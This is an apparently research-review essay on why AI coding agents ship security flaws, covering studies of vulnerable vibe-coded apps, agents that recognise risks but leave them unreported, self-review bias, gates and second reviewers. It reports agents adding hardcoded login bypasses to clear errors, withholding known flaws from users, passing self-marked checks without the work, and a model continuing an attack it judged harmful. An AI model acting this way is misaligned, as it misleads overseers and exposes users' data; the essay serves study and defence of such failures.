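The first three kinds of guidance made no clear difference, even though the published principles directly addressed the flaw in 19 of the 27 later tasks. This fits the SusVibes oracle result, where the agent was told the right type of flaw but not the specific check its code needed. The most detailed guidance worked best, but only someone who already knows the flaw can write that guidance. A principle for a class of code is the more practical aim because it can apply to tasks nobody has analysed yet.

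Guo and colleagues' system, PRECEPT, writes such principles automatically. It starts with published advice and runs the agent on training tasks. When the agent fails, PRECEPT works out whether the relevant principle was missing, unread, misapplied or too strict, and drafts a change. It keeps the change only if new runs suggest that it helps without breaking much more of the code. For example, a principle on redirecting visitors to another page didn't stop the agent from accepting addresses that begin with two slashes, which can lead to a different website. PRECEPT rewrote the principle to require a stricter check.

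In 11.5% of runs, agents given the resulting principles repeated the type of flaw they had fixed, compared with 26.7% without the principles. On new tasks from SeCodePLT, a benchmark of small Python problems, the share of working code that was secure rose from 80–82% to 97–98%, and the agents produced at least as much working code as before. But the principles can spread mistakes. One that PRECEPT derived from leaks of sensitive information led agents to fill in templates in a way that broke many web pages.

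The method did not help on SusVibes. Guo and colleagues repeated the process with 184 of its tasks, and on the 48 they held back for testing, agents wrote working and secure code in 6.9% of runs, with or without the learned principles. A test this small would detect only a large difference, but the researchers identify three likely reasons for the failure.

One problem is that agents forgot the guiding principles during long runs. A typical SusVibes run involved 108 tool calls, compared with nine on SeCodePLT, and agents rarely went back to the principles after they started editing. Another is that lessons didn't carry over between tasks, since 98% of the security problems that PRECEPT identified during training concerned a single task.

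The third is that about half of the 30 tasks they examined required knowledge of how the project handles security. Even when a general principle applied, the agent could use it in the wrong place. In a task from Jinja, a tool for generating web pages, Codex correctly cleaned the values of a page element's attributes, but the flaw was in the attributes' names, where a space lets an attacker add a new attribute that runs code.

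## Why agents ship flaws they could have recognised

Agents often write flaws that they are able to avoid. When Deng and colleagues had an agent rebuild features that had once introduced a vulnerability, the flaw came back in about a quarter of runs. Asking for code that was "ready for production" cut that rate by more than half, although the phrase contains no advice about security.

### Vulnerabilities in 200 live applications

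Before that experiment, Deng and colleagues randomly picked 200 of the 984 web applications in their collection that were live on the internet. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities using AI auditors and human checks, and rated 65.8% of them critical or high severity. Of the 200 applications, 182 (91%) had at least one vulnerability, and those applications had a median of six.

Three categories account for 60% of the total:

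- broken access control (339), which affected 64% of the applications and would include the clinic's missing ownership check
- injection (199), where text from a visitor ends up running as a command or as part of a page
- authentication failures (176), where the application doesn't properly check who a visitor is

About 77% of the access control flaws were in code that runs on the server. Someone who tests an application by clicking through its pages would rarely notice them, because every page seems to work.

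Small applications also had vulnerabilities. Those with up to 5,000 lines of code averaged 2.1, compared with 12.4 for those with more than 20,000 lines, but the small ones had almost four times as many per line of code.

The study has no comparison group of human-written applications, so it can't show whether agents write less secure applications than people do.

### Three causes and eight failure modes

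Two of the researchers read the faulty code, the saved changes that introduced it, and any nearby comments to work out how each vulnerability arose. They identified eight failure modes with three underlying causes, which they call memory, objective and knowledge defects.

| Cause | Failure mode | Vulnerabilities | Critical or high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost obligations (13.5%) | Incomplete change propagation | 110 | 66% |
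| | Forgotten obligations | 50 | 90% |
| Security subordinated to getting things working (23.1%) | Demo-oriented design | 174 | 79% |
| | Function-fix side effects | 100 | 77% |
| Requirements never recognised or wrongly assumed (63.4%) | Hidden security rules | 658 | 58% |
| | User-dependent security | 72 | 67% |
| | Hallucination | 13 | 62% |
| | Insecure instructions | 9 | 100% |

**Lost obligations.** An agent may apply a security rule in one place and lose track of it elsewhere. In one application, the agent wrote a check for a valid access key and applied it to a new group of addresses, but left 11 older addresses open. Agents also build new pages without a check that the rest of the application performs.

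Agents also put off security work and never return to it. One login page looked up a user by email address and logged them in straight away. The code included a comment to add password verification once the database had a password field. Nobody did, so anyone who knew a user's email address could log in as that user.

**Some agents put getting an application working ahead of making it secure.** They design it as if it were only a demonstration. One agent stored secret access tokens in the visitor's browser and "encrypted" them with base64, a standard encoding that anyone can reverse. A comment described this as for a demo, but the application went live.

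Other agents weaken a defence to get rid of an error. When a login service kept returning an error, one agent added a second way to log in, with a user name and password written into the code. Repairs in general seem to carry this risk. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) classified 170 cases in which an agent's repair left the code vulnerable without any visible failure. In 52 of them, the repair had created a new vulnerability. Ten of those new vulnerabilities were passwords, signing keys or similar secrets written into the code, often next to login code that was otherwise correct.

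Agents sometimes ship flaws because they never recognised a requirement or wrongly assumed one. More than half of the vulnerabilities came from breaking a security rule that the user hadn't stated and that didn't visibly affect how the application worked. For example, one application inserted another service's reply into its own page without neutralising any code in it, so an attacker could run code in a visitor's browser.

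In other cases the agent relied on the user to take a precaution. One agent built an application that saved database backups in the project folder, and assumed that the user would keep them out of the public repository. The user published them, including names, email addresses and scrambled passwords.

Hallucination led to a few flaws that are hard to spot. One agent called an encryption function that doesn't exist. The surrounding code handled the error, so the application kept running and stored its secrets without effective encryption.

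Finally, some users asked for something unsafe. One project's instruction file told the agent to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which only shifts each character along, and the agent did so. Deng and colleagues could identify these cases only when the instruction was still in the project files, so their count of nine is probably too low.

### Failures of foresight and failures to act

Deng and colleagues' examples fall roughly into cases where the agent failed to foresee the harm and cases where it foresaw the harm but failed to act on it, though they don't sort the failure modes this way themselves.

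Most violations of hidden security rules look like failures of foresight. If the clinic's agent never considers that one patient might request another's letter, it has no reason to write the ownership check. But finished code doesn't show what an agent considered, so some agents may have thought of the rule and ignored it.

Forgotten obligations are failures to act, because the note in the code shows that the agent had seen the gap. Demo-oriented design and function-fix side effects are mostly failures to act too. An agent that builds a way around the login page knows that the page is there to keep people out, even if it hasn't thought through who might use the bypass.

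The other failure modes have mixed causes. An agent that protects new addresses but not old ones has foreseen the danger but missed some of the places where it applies. An agent that calls an encryption function that doesn't exist has foreseen the danger and tried to act, but hasn't tested the result. With the exposed backups, the agent may have failed to foresee what an inexperienced user would do, or failed to tell the user what to do. With the Caesar cipher, the agent may not have recognised the weakness, or may have recognised it and obeyed anyway.

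By this division, the three modes that are mainly failures to act account for 324 vulnerabilities, or 27% of the total. About 80% of these were of critical or high severity, compared with 58% for hidden security rules, probably because a shortcut often removes a whole defence, such as the password check, while a hidden rule may affect only one field on one page. Getting agents to act on what they already know could therefore prevent more of the serious harm than the 27% suggests.

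### Rebuilding the features that went wrong

To learn what makes these flaws more or less likely, Deng and colleagues chose 70 of them for the rebuilding experiment, covering every failure mode except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce. In the baseline version, the agent ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, and received a short request of the kind a non-expert might write. Seven other versions each changed one thing. No request mentioned the flaw the researchers were looking for. They ran each version three times per flaw, for a total of 1,680 runs (70 × 8 × 3).

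The table shows how often the flaw returned:

| Version | Lost obligations (51 runs) | Getting things working (69 runs) | Unrecognised requirements (90 runs) | All (210 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 20% | 38% | 20% | 25.7% |
| "Ready for production" | 8% | 17% | 8% | 11.0% |
| Security-hardening skill | 14% | 17% | 7% | 11.9% |
| "Write well-structured code" | 16% | 28% | 23% | 22.9% |
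| "Review your changes" | 18% | 32% | 21% | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 24% | 29% | 26% | 26.2% |
| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 29% | 42% | 43% | 39.5% |
| Detailed technical request | 39% | 55% | 42% | 45.7% |

The baseline figure doesn't show that the agent in the experiment was safer than the agents that wrote the original applications. The researchers chose cases in which an agent had already written the flaw, so even the same agent would probably have avoided some of these flaws on a second attempt. The scoring also covered only the original flaw, so a version that broke the feature or added a different vulnerability could still score well.

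Even so, the phrase "ready for production" more than halved the rate at which the flaws returned, which is hard to explain unless the agent already knew how to avoid many of them. For hidden security rules, the rate fell from 16 of 66 runs to 4. In Farinha's terms, these look like specification failures, where a model can build a protection but doesn't work out that the task needs it. The phrase may work because the agent infers from it that real people will use the application, so a demonstration isn't good enough.

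A security-hardening skill, a set of written security instructions for the agent, worked about as well. So did Andročec's list of security requirements, which roughly halved the number of confirmed problems. Andročec's study counted every problem in a new application, whereas this one looked for a single known flaw, so the similar reductions may be a coincidence.

These results look much better than those from SusVibes, where telling an agent the true type of flaw barely helped. The SusVibes agent ran on an older model, and many of its tasks depended on details of a large existing project. The flaws in vibe-coded applications tend to be more ordinary, such as a missing check on who may open a page. An agent that takes security seriously can probably avoid many of them without further help.

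Asking the agent to review its changes made little or no difference. The flaw returned in 23.8% of those runs, 1.9 points below the baseline. With 210 runs per version, the uncertainty is about 8 points either way, even if all the runs were independent, so the results are consistent with a modest benefit or none. For hidden security rules, the flaw returned in 16 of 66 runs with the review and 16 of 66 without it. An agent may check its changes mainly against the request, which didn't mention the missing rule.

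The detailed technical request was the most harmful change. Deng and colleagues concluded from the agents' records of their work that agents followed detailed instructions more literally and used less of their own judgement. For example, if the clinic asks for "an address that takes a letter number, fetches that letter from the database and returns it", an agent that builds exactly this leaves out the ownership check. "Let patients read their letters" gives the agent less guidance, but "their" at least suggests that patients should see only their own letters.

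The detailed requests may also have contained part of the original mistake. The researchers reconstructed each task from an application that had the flaw, and a precise description of how such an application works can include the insecure design. Either way, the researchers advise users not to supply technical details they don't fully understand.

A stronger model helped only up to a point. The flaw returned much less often with Terra than with the weaker Luna, but about as often with the stronger Sol as with Terra.

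No version avoided every flaw, and half of the 70 flaws returned in at least three of the eight versions.

### Knowing about a risk and delivering it anyway

In the rebuilding experiment, the flaw returned in 434 runs, and the agent had acknowledged the risk in 90 of them (20.7%). This doesn't show how often agents ignore the risks they notice, because Deng and colleagues don't report how many of the 1,246 secure runs also included an acknowledgement. If agents had acknowledged the risk in 500 of the secure runs, they would have acted on 85% of acknowledged risks (500 of 590), but if they had done so in only 50, the figure would be 36% (50 of 140).

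The figure may also understate awareness, because an agent can know about a risk without mentioning it. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, tested this by asking agents about code they had just written. The researchers removed a piece of code from real C and C++ projects and had agents rewrite it from a short description. The missing code needed a defence against a memory error, such as a check that the program doesn't read past the end of a block of data. Each task had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere in the project had the defence and one in which it didn't.

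The agents tended to copy the pattern they saw in similar code. Across five models, the share of solutions that compiled and avoided the flaw was 35 percentage points lower on average when that code was insecure. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the share fell from 91% to 42%.

For three of the models, Sun and colleagues then asked agents that had written vulnerable solutions, in the same conversation, whether their code contained any bugs. On average, the agents named the specific flaw 69.9% of the time. But agents rarely mentioned the flaw when they handed over the work. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user about it in 11.8% of its vulnerable solutions and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while the other three models never did.

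The researchers questioned only agents whose code had the flaw, so an agent that reports a bug in everything would score well. Asking about bugs also hints that there may be one. But naming the exact flaw is harder than saying that some bug exists, so the result is still good evidence that the agents had relevant knowledge they hadn't used.

When Sun and colleagues instead asked the agents why they had written the code that way, they cited similar code elsewhere in the project in 76.5% of their answers. A model's account of its own reasons may not be accurate, but these answers are consistent with the experiment, which changed only the surrounding code. Agents usually have good reasons to match a project's existing style, but at the clinic that habit could do harm. If an older appointments page fetches records by number alone, the agent may build the letter page the same way.

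Reminders reduced this copying but did not end it. A general security reminder and a warning not to bring in bugs from existing code each narrowed the gap between the secure and insecure projects for every model, but the gap was still between 11 and 32 points. In a separate test on web applications, the warning also made agents benefit less from secure examples. It seems to have made them rely less on all existing code, without helping them tell good code from bad.

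Quizzes also suggest that models know more about security than their code shows. Patir, Guo and colleagues (*SoK*, 2026) wrote 6,382 questions about published secure-coding rules and compared models' scores with the share of their programs that both worked and were secure. Quiz scores were 47.9 points higher than scores on CWEval's short programming tasks, and 72.9 points higher than scores on BaxBench, where models write complete applications. The size of these gaps means little by itself. Answering a fixed-answer question is much easier than writing an application, and many BaxBench programs failed because they didn't run.

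An agent can recognise a danger, act on it, and still leave the flaw in place. In one example, a model with extra security training had to write code that puts a visitor's text into the header of a web server's reply. It correctly decided to check the text first, but it checked only that the characters were valid. It didn't look for line breaks, which an attacker can use to add extra headers.

Models also act in ways that contradict their answers in tasks other than building software. Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project during a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, October 2026) reports that in simulated replays, the model frequently continued the attack even where it answered, when asked separately, that this would harm real people.

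### Blocking completion until the risk is resolved

Deng and colleagues propose that when an agent acknowledges a risk and doesn't resolve it, the harness should stop it from finishing. They didn't test this. Say the clinic's agent writes in its notes that patients may be able to open each other's letters. The harness would record this as an open risk and refuse to put the application online until one of three things happened:

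- the agent fixes the problem, and a test shows that one patient can't open another's letter
- the agent provides evidence that the risk doesn't apply
- a person with the authority to accept the risk does so

A similar gate already exists for security scans. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a coding agent that can edit files freely on a developer's computer but can't send code to a shared repository until a scan has covered its latest edits. If the agent edits the code after a scan, it needs a new scan. The gate comes before the repository because a developer can undo changes on their own computer, but other people and systems may start using code as soon as it is shared.

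A gate's reliability depends on the evidence it checks. *IACDM* (2026), which presents a method for developing software with AI, reports that its first gates relied on a list of conditions that the agent itself marked as met, so an agent could pass without doing the work. In the later version, a separate process monitors the test runs and records whether they passed, and the agent has no tool for changing that record. For the clinic, such a gate would not accept the agent's statement "I have added an ownership check" as proof.

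Blocking also can't help with risks that nobody has mentioned. If a gate had secured all 90 runs where the agent acknowledged the risk, the flaw would still have returned in 344 of the 1,680 runs. That would have cut the overall rate from 25.8% to 20.5%, a much smaller improvement than "ready for production" achieved alone.

The method should work best for forgotten obligations. Before release, a harness can search for leftover notes such as "add password verification here" and prompt the agent about each one. This would help with flaws that the security-hardening skill did not reduce, since they returned in 6 of 21 runs with or without it.

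The most obvious drawback of strict rules is that they can prevent legitimate work. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (2026) measured this for a restriction on network access, a different safeguard with a similar trade-off. On a task that required downloading software packages, turning on the restriction in Claude Code cut the attack success rate from 100% to zero. It also cut task success from 96% to 76%, because it blocked a download the task needed.

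An agent pushed to remove a risk may break the product. When Patir and colleagues gave models the security principles relevant to each task, the share of working programs that were secure rose by 12.4 percentage points. But fewer programs worked, so the share of all programs that both worked and were secure fell by 1.1 points. In another of their tests, a model asked to criticise and improve its own code switched to stronger encryption that the rest of the program couldn't decrypt. A gate therefore has to check both that the risk is gone and that the feature still works.

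False alarms also become a bigger problem, because each one now delays the release. The long list in the earlier clinic example had 16 false alarms, which would take eight hours to clear at half an hour each. It would make sense to block the release only for harms that are severe or hard to undo, such as a leak of medical letters, and to let the agent record the rest as warnings.

Someone also has to decide what happens when the agent can't resolve a risk. Deng and colleagues note that agents leave many security decisions to users who lack the expertise to make them. A clinic manager who sees a message about "insecure direct object references" and a button marked "accept" may well press the button to get the application online. Even with the gate, the flaw would then ship because the manager, instead of the agent, failed to act on it. It would help to describe the flaw plainly, such as "any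 patient could read any other patient's letters", and to require a fix by default.

Finally, if a gate responds only to the risks an agent states, the agent can pass more easily by stating fewer. Training agents to finish tasks behind such a gate could reward them for leaving risks out of their notes. As a safeguard, the gate could draw on sources the agent doesn't control, such as scanners and standard tests, so that omitting a risk wouldn't be enough to get past it.

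## Whether agents judge their own work too kindly

Models tend to rate their own work more favourably when they review it in the same conversation where they made it. In the most direct test, a model could tell working patches from failing ones almost perfectly in a new conversation, but less well when the patches appeared as its own earlier output. Telling a model that it was the author made much less difference.

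Having an agent review its own work is the easiest check to run, and often the only one. If the clinic's agent finishes the letter page and then rates it safe, that rating may decide whether the page goes online.

### Three reasons why self-review might differ

A shared blind spot is a gap in knowledge or attention that affects both the writing and the review. If the clinic's agent doesn't realise that patients can edit the number in a web address, it will leave out the ownership check and then miss the omission when it reviews its work.

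A model with a preference for familiar text gives higher ratings to the kind of text it would write. Researchers often measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when the model can easily predict the text. Self-preference is the broader term for a model favouring its own output over that of other models, whatever the cause.

Commitment to an earlier answer is a model's tendency to stick with what it has already said. It depends on the conversation history, while the other two depend on the work itself.

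Researchers can tell these explanations apart by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the model still goes easy on its own work:

| Explanation | Same work, new conversation | Same work, neutral style |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | Still lenient | Still lenient |
| Preference for familiar text | Still lenient | Less lenient |
| Commitment to an earlier answer | Less lenient | Still lenient |

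More than one explanation can be true at once, so a change may remove only part of the leniency.

### The same work in a different place

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tried moving the work to a new conversation. Self-attribution bias is their name for a model's tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model took it. Ten models rated code patches and computer actions, such as forwarding an email, in three arrangements:

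- New conversation: the user presents the work and asks for a rating.
- Later turn: the work appears as the model's own previous reply, and the user then asks for a rating.
- Same reply: the model produces the work and rates it straight away.

For code correctness, the models wrote patches for real problems in open-source projects. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that many of the patches would be faulty. They then ran each project's tests to see which patches worked.

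They measured how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches using AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A perfect reviewer scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

| Where the model rated its own patches | AUROC | Pairs in the wrong order |
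|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 0.99 | about 1 in 100 |
| Later turn | 0.92 | about 8 in 100 |
| Same reply | 0.89 | about 11 in 100 |

The ratings separated passing patches from failing ones less well because they rose more for the failing ones. If a harness released every patch rated 7 or higher, self-review would let more failing patches through.

AUROC measures only whether the ratings put patches in the right order, and the tests checked whether each patch solved the problem, not whether it was secure. The 0.99 therefore doesn't mean that a model in a new conversation catches nearly every flaw.

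In another setting, every patch contained a security flaw, so approving one was always a mistake. Models were five times as likely to approve a patch when the conversation presented it as their own work.

In a simulation involving confidential emails, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own action. Large shifts in the opposite direction were a tenth to a fifth as common.

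Where the work appeared in the conversation affected ratings much more than any statement about who wrote it. In a new conversation, Khullar and colleagues told each model that it had written an insecure patch, that another model had written it, or nothing about who wrote it. A model's average ratings in these three cases were usually within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale.

Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason more before answering had no consistent effect on the bias either.

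The bias is also easy to miss in testing. Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples because that is easy to run and repeat. When a model rated another model's patches, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even when the patches appeared where its own replies would be. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that self-review works, and might set the approval threshold too low for patches the agent writes itself.

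A patch's position in the model's turn can't fully explain the bias, which was strongest when the model had actually written the patch. Khullar and colleagues take this as a sign that models recognise their own answers in some way. However, some bias also appeared for computer actions that the model hadn't taken.

The models in this study date from 2025 or earlier, and the exchanges were short. An agent that builds an application over hundreds of steps may behave differently, especially if the harness replaces the early part of the conversation with a summary.

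Agents can still find some faults in their own work despite this bias. The agents in Sun and colleagues' experiment could often name the flaw in their own code when asked in the same conversation. They might have done better in a new conversation, but the experiment didn't test that.

### Earlier evidence of commitment

A simpler experiment had already shown that seeing an earlier answer makes a model less likely to change it. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked models to choose between two latitudes for a city. They then asked again, either showing or hiding the first answer and sometimes adding advice attributed to another model. Gemma 3 12B changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible.

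The models also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted them. The clinic's agent might therefore approve a flawed design when reviewing its own work, but abandon a sound one as soon as somebody objects.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, found a similar effect by placing the same mistake in two positions. In one version, the user's message contained a wrong answer or a faulty step of reasoning. In the other, the same error appeared at the start of the model's own reply, and the model had to continue from there. The "self-correction blind spot" is the share of its ability to recover that a model loses when the error is its own:

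blind spot = 1 − (accuracy after its own error / accuracy after the user's error)

For example, a model that reaches the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error and 28% of the time after its own has a blind spot of 65%. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models. None of them were reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 had a blind spot of 41.4%.

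Despite its name, this is evidence of commitment more than of a shared blind spot as defined above, because the models could correct the same error when it came from the user. Tsui traces the failure to training data. Most ordinary training conversations contained no words that signal a correction, such as "wait" or "however", while data produced by reasoning models contained many. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average.

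A word that helps a model reconsider a sum may not help an agent notice a missing security rule. In Deng and colleagues' experiment, telling agents to review their changes made little or no difference to how often known flaws returned.

### Evidence against a general bias

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 recognised its own summaries 73.5% of the time, and that training a model to recognise its own text better also made it favour that text more. This suggested that models favour their own work because they recognise it. Later experiments on code and security decisions had different results.

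Barkhordar and Thapa (2026), in *Style, Not Self*, showed five models short Python solutions and asked each model whether it had written them. Balanced accuracy, the average of a model's success rates on its own code and on other models' code, was between 49% and 58%, and guessing would score 50%. GPT-5 never claimed a solution as its own in 1,668 attempts.

Models then chose the better of two solutions without knowing who wrote either. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a clear preference for its own code. It chose its own solution over DeepSeek-V3's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, judging the same pairs, chose Claude's 63.4% of the time. This 11.8-point difference disappeared after software removed the comments and type labels and replaced the variable names with neutral ones.

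Much of the preference was for documented code. When only one solution came with a written description of what it did, Claude Haiku chose that solution 84% of the time. It also favoured documented code when judging two other models' work. This could still mislead a review at the clinic, since a comment such as "returns the patient's own letter" may make a function look safe when it never checks whose letter it is returning.

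The solutions averaged only 7 to 20 lines, and most of the judges were small or fast models. A larger model reviewing a longer patch may have more to recognise.

In *Structured but Fragile*, Malacaria and Zhang (2026) tested whether a model favours a security plan that carries its own name. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok each chose defences for seven systems, such as a shop's payment network, within a limited budget. The researchers then swapped the names, so that each model rated a plan labelled as its own but made by another model. They compared these ratings with those each model had given the same plans when the plans were unnamed.

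On a six-point scale, ChatGPT's ratings rose by 0.33 and Claude's by 0.11, while Gemini's fell by 0.26 and Grok's by 0.19. The average change was zero.

Other labels had a large effect. When the researchers called a deliberately poor plan the "optimal defender", its average rating rose from 1.76 to 3.44. With less specific instructions and numerical scores, the models rated it above the best plan in 71% of cases. An agent may therefore influence a reviewer more by calling its work "a secure upload page" than by saying who wrote it.

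Authorship labels can have some effect, however. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences, so there was no writing style to recognise. In anonymous ratings, self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of each selection and the strictness of each judge, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

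The researchers then labelled selections of similar quality as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". Ratings were 0.43 points higher with the first label on a scale from 1 to 7, regardless of who had made the selection. This is fairly close to the result of Khullar and colleagues, who found that stated authorship mattered little. The 0.43 points are about 7% of the scale, and the half point in Khullar and colleagues' study is 5% of a scale from 0 to 10.

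### Why these results can all hold

The experiments changed different things:

| Study | What changed | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Khullar and colleagues | Position of the work in the conversation | Often large, mainly for the model's own work |
| Khullar and colleagues | Statement of who wrote it | Usually less than 0.5 points on a ten-point scale |
| Chae and colleagues | "Your own" or "another language model" | 0.43 points on a seven-point scale |
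| Malacaria and Zhang | Name of the model on a plan | None on average |
| Barkhordar and Thapa | Comments, variable names and formatting | The one clear self-preference disappeared |

The last two studies are good evidence that models don't automatically favour work attributed to them, and that some apparent self-preference is a preference for a certain style. But neither study had a model review work in the same conversation where it had produced that work. An agent that builds the clinic application and then checks it in the same session is doing what Khullar and colleagues tested, so their result is the most relevant to self-review.

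It is unclear why the bias is strongest for patches that models actually wrote if they can barely identify their own code. Signs of authorship may affect a model's ratings even if the model can't report those signs when asked. Such signs exist, since a simple trained classifier could still match most of Barkhordar and Thapa's solutions to their authors after the style changes. Nobody has shown that these signs affect ratings in self-review.

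### Errors that survive a new conversation

*Cross-Context Review* (2026) proposes reviewing work in a separate conversation from the one that produced it. This should reduce the model's commitment to its earlier work, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks, and newer models still favour their own answers in new conversations.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on 620 questions from doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 positions. Revealing the models' names slightly weakened the effect.

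All the judges ranked the same answers, so better quality can't explain the difference. A judge may favor answers that are written in a familiar style or that match what it has learned. A model that has wrongly learned that a drug is safe in pregnancy will recommend it in an answer and then approve that recommendation as a judge.

To separate favouritism from difficulty in judging, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly or less well than a rival and measured how often the model preferred its own answer. They then replaced that answer with a similarly poor one from a third model and measured how often the model preferred the replacement to the rival's answer. They counted as self-preference only how much more often the model chose its own answer than the replacement.

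This comparison accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods measured. On short Python tasks, Llama 3.1 8B gave its own failing code an average 29.6% chance of being the better solution, only one point more than it gave other models' failing code. For Qwen2.5 72B the figure was 25.8%, which was 10.3 points more than it gave other models' failing code. So most of the errors came from the models' inability to judge the question, though some favouritism remained. The models were mostly small or old by current standards.

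A stronger model can also judge its own work too kindly, even if it makes few errors overall. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked models whether code would pass particular tests, then compared the answers with the real results. GPT-5 was right 97% of the time. But when code failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to miss the failure in its own code as in code from an unrelated model.

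This ratio could be high without any favouritism. If GPT-5 misreads a task and writes code that fits the misreading, it may misread the task again when it reviews the code, but easily spot another model's unrelated mistake. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they account for each item's difficulty, but difficulty doesn't capture a misreading particular to one model.

Tsui also tested errors that models had made naturally and left uncorrected. When the same errors appeared in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Commitment therefore explains at least a small share of these failures. The rest may come from shared blind spots, although the test can't show whether the models lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

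Different models can share blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that errors were about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider.

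External evidence can expose a flaw that an agent would miss by rereading its code. A survey of earlier research, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024), concluded that self-correction works in tasks with reliable external feedback. For the clinic, that feedback could come from a test that logs in as one patient and requests another patient's letter. If the letter opens, the agent has proof of the flaw however highly it rated its own code, though someone first has to think of running the test.

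## Review by a fresh session, another model or a person

A second reviewer usually finds some of what the first one missed, but less than it would if their mistakes were unrelated. In one test, two sessions of the same model found 43% of the errors in a set of programs and documents, while a pair of different models found 57%. People can know things about an organisation that aren't in its code, but reading a model's analysis first may narrow what they look for.

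### What a second reviewer can add

Suppose two reviewers check the clinic application and each finds 60% of its flaws. How many they find together depends on whether they miss the same ones. If m is the share that each reviewer misses and r is the correlation between their misses, then:

share that both miss = m² + r × m × (1 − m)

With m = 0.4, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Both miss | At least one finds |
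|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.72 |
| 1 (always the same) | 0.40 | 0.60 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer adds 12 points, half as much as an independent reviewer would.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that a coding agent and a reviewer from the same model family are close to the bottom row because they share training data and design. It also argues that a reviewer with no outside specification can only check the code against itself. At the clinic, such a reviewer could see that the letter page returns any letter, but would have to guess that patients should see only their own.

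The share of flaws stopped also depends on how the reviews are combined. If three independent reviewers each find 60% of flaws, letting any one objection block a release stops 94% of flaws (1 − 0.4³). Requiring two objections stops 65%, slightly more than one reviewer alone. A majority vote is good at discarding false alarms, but it also discards flaws that only one reviewer noticed.

### How much reviewers overlap

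In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) tested pairs of reviewers on 30 short programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6, each with five planted errors. Two fresh sessions of Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one session of Claude and one of a different model found 56.7%. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.006).

The gain may come from GPT-5.4 being better at this task rather than from using a different model. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two sessions of GPT-5.4, the strongest outside reviewer. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, scored no higher than Claude reviewing its own work.

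Song also reports the Jaccard overlap, the number of errors both reviewers found divided by the number at least one found. It was 52.2% for two sessions of one model and 37% to 46% for different models. Independent reviewers who each found half the errors would overlap by only 33%, and a single Claude session found 27% on average, which would make the chance overlap even lower. So misses seem to be correlated even between models from different companies, though less than between sessions of one model.

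The data have weaknesses. Software matched findings to planted errors by location and keywords, so it could miss a correct finding that was worded differently. The Claude records also contain no raw output. Song excluded one run because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the results files.

A fresh session of the same model may add little by itself. In *Cross-Context Review*, which used the same 30 pieces of work, a fresh session found 27.1% of the errors and a review in the original conversation found 28.3%. The fresh session raised fewer false alarms, but the two did not differ significantly on a score that combines precision and recall. The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original conversation, which had a precision of 21%.

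Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own patches much better in a new conversation, which seems to conflict with Song's result. But Khullar's models rated whole patches, while Song's had to locate individual errors. A new conversation may make a model less lenient without helping it find errors it wouldn't otherwise check for.

Other evidence on how much models' findings overlap is mixed. *Ensembling Large Language Models for Code Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found that each of five models caught some vulnerable code that others missed. *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026) had five models review 150 code changes. All five found something in 55 of the changes, and none found anything in 19. The paper concludes that the models mostly find the same bugs, so a second model mainly adds false alarms.

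However, its figures don't support that conclusion. Reported recall falls from 29.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 alone to 22.6% for Haiku and Sonnet together, which can't happen when the pair keeps every finding from both models. If the precision and recall columns are swapped, the second model raised recall substantially, from 48.6% to 62.7%.

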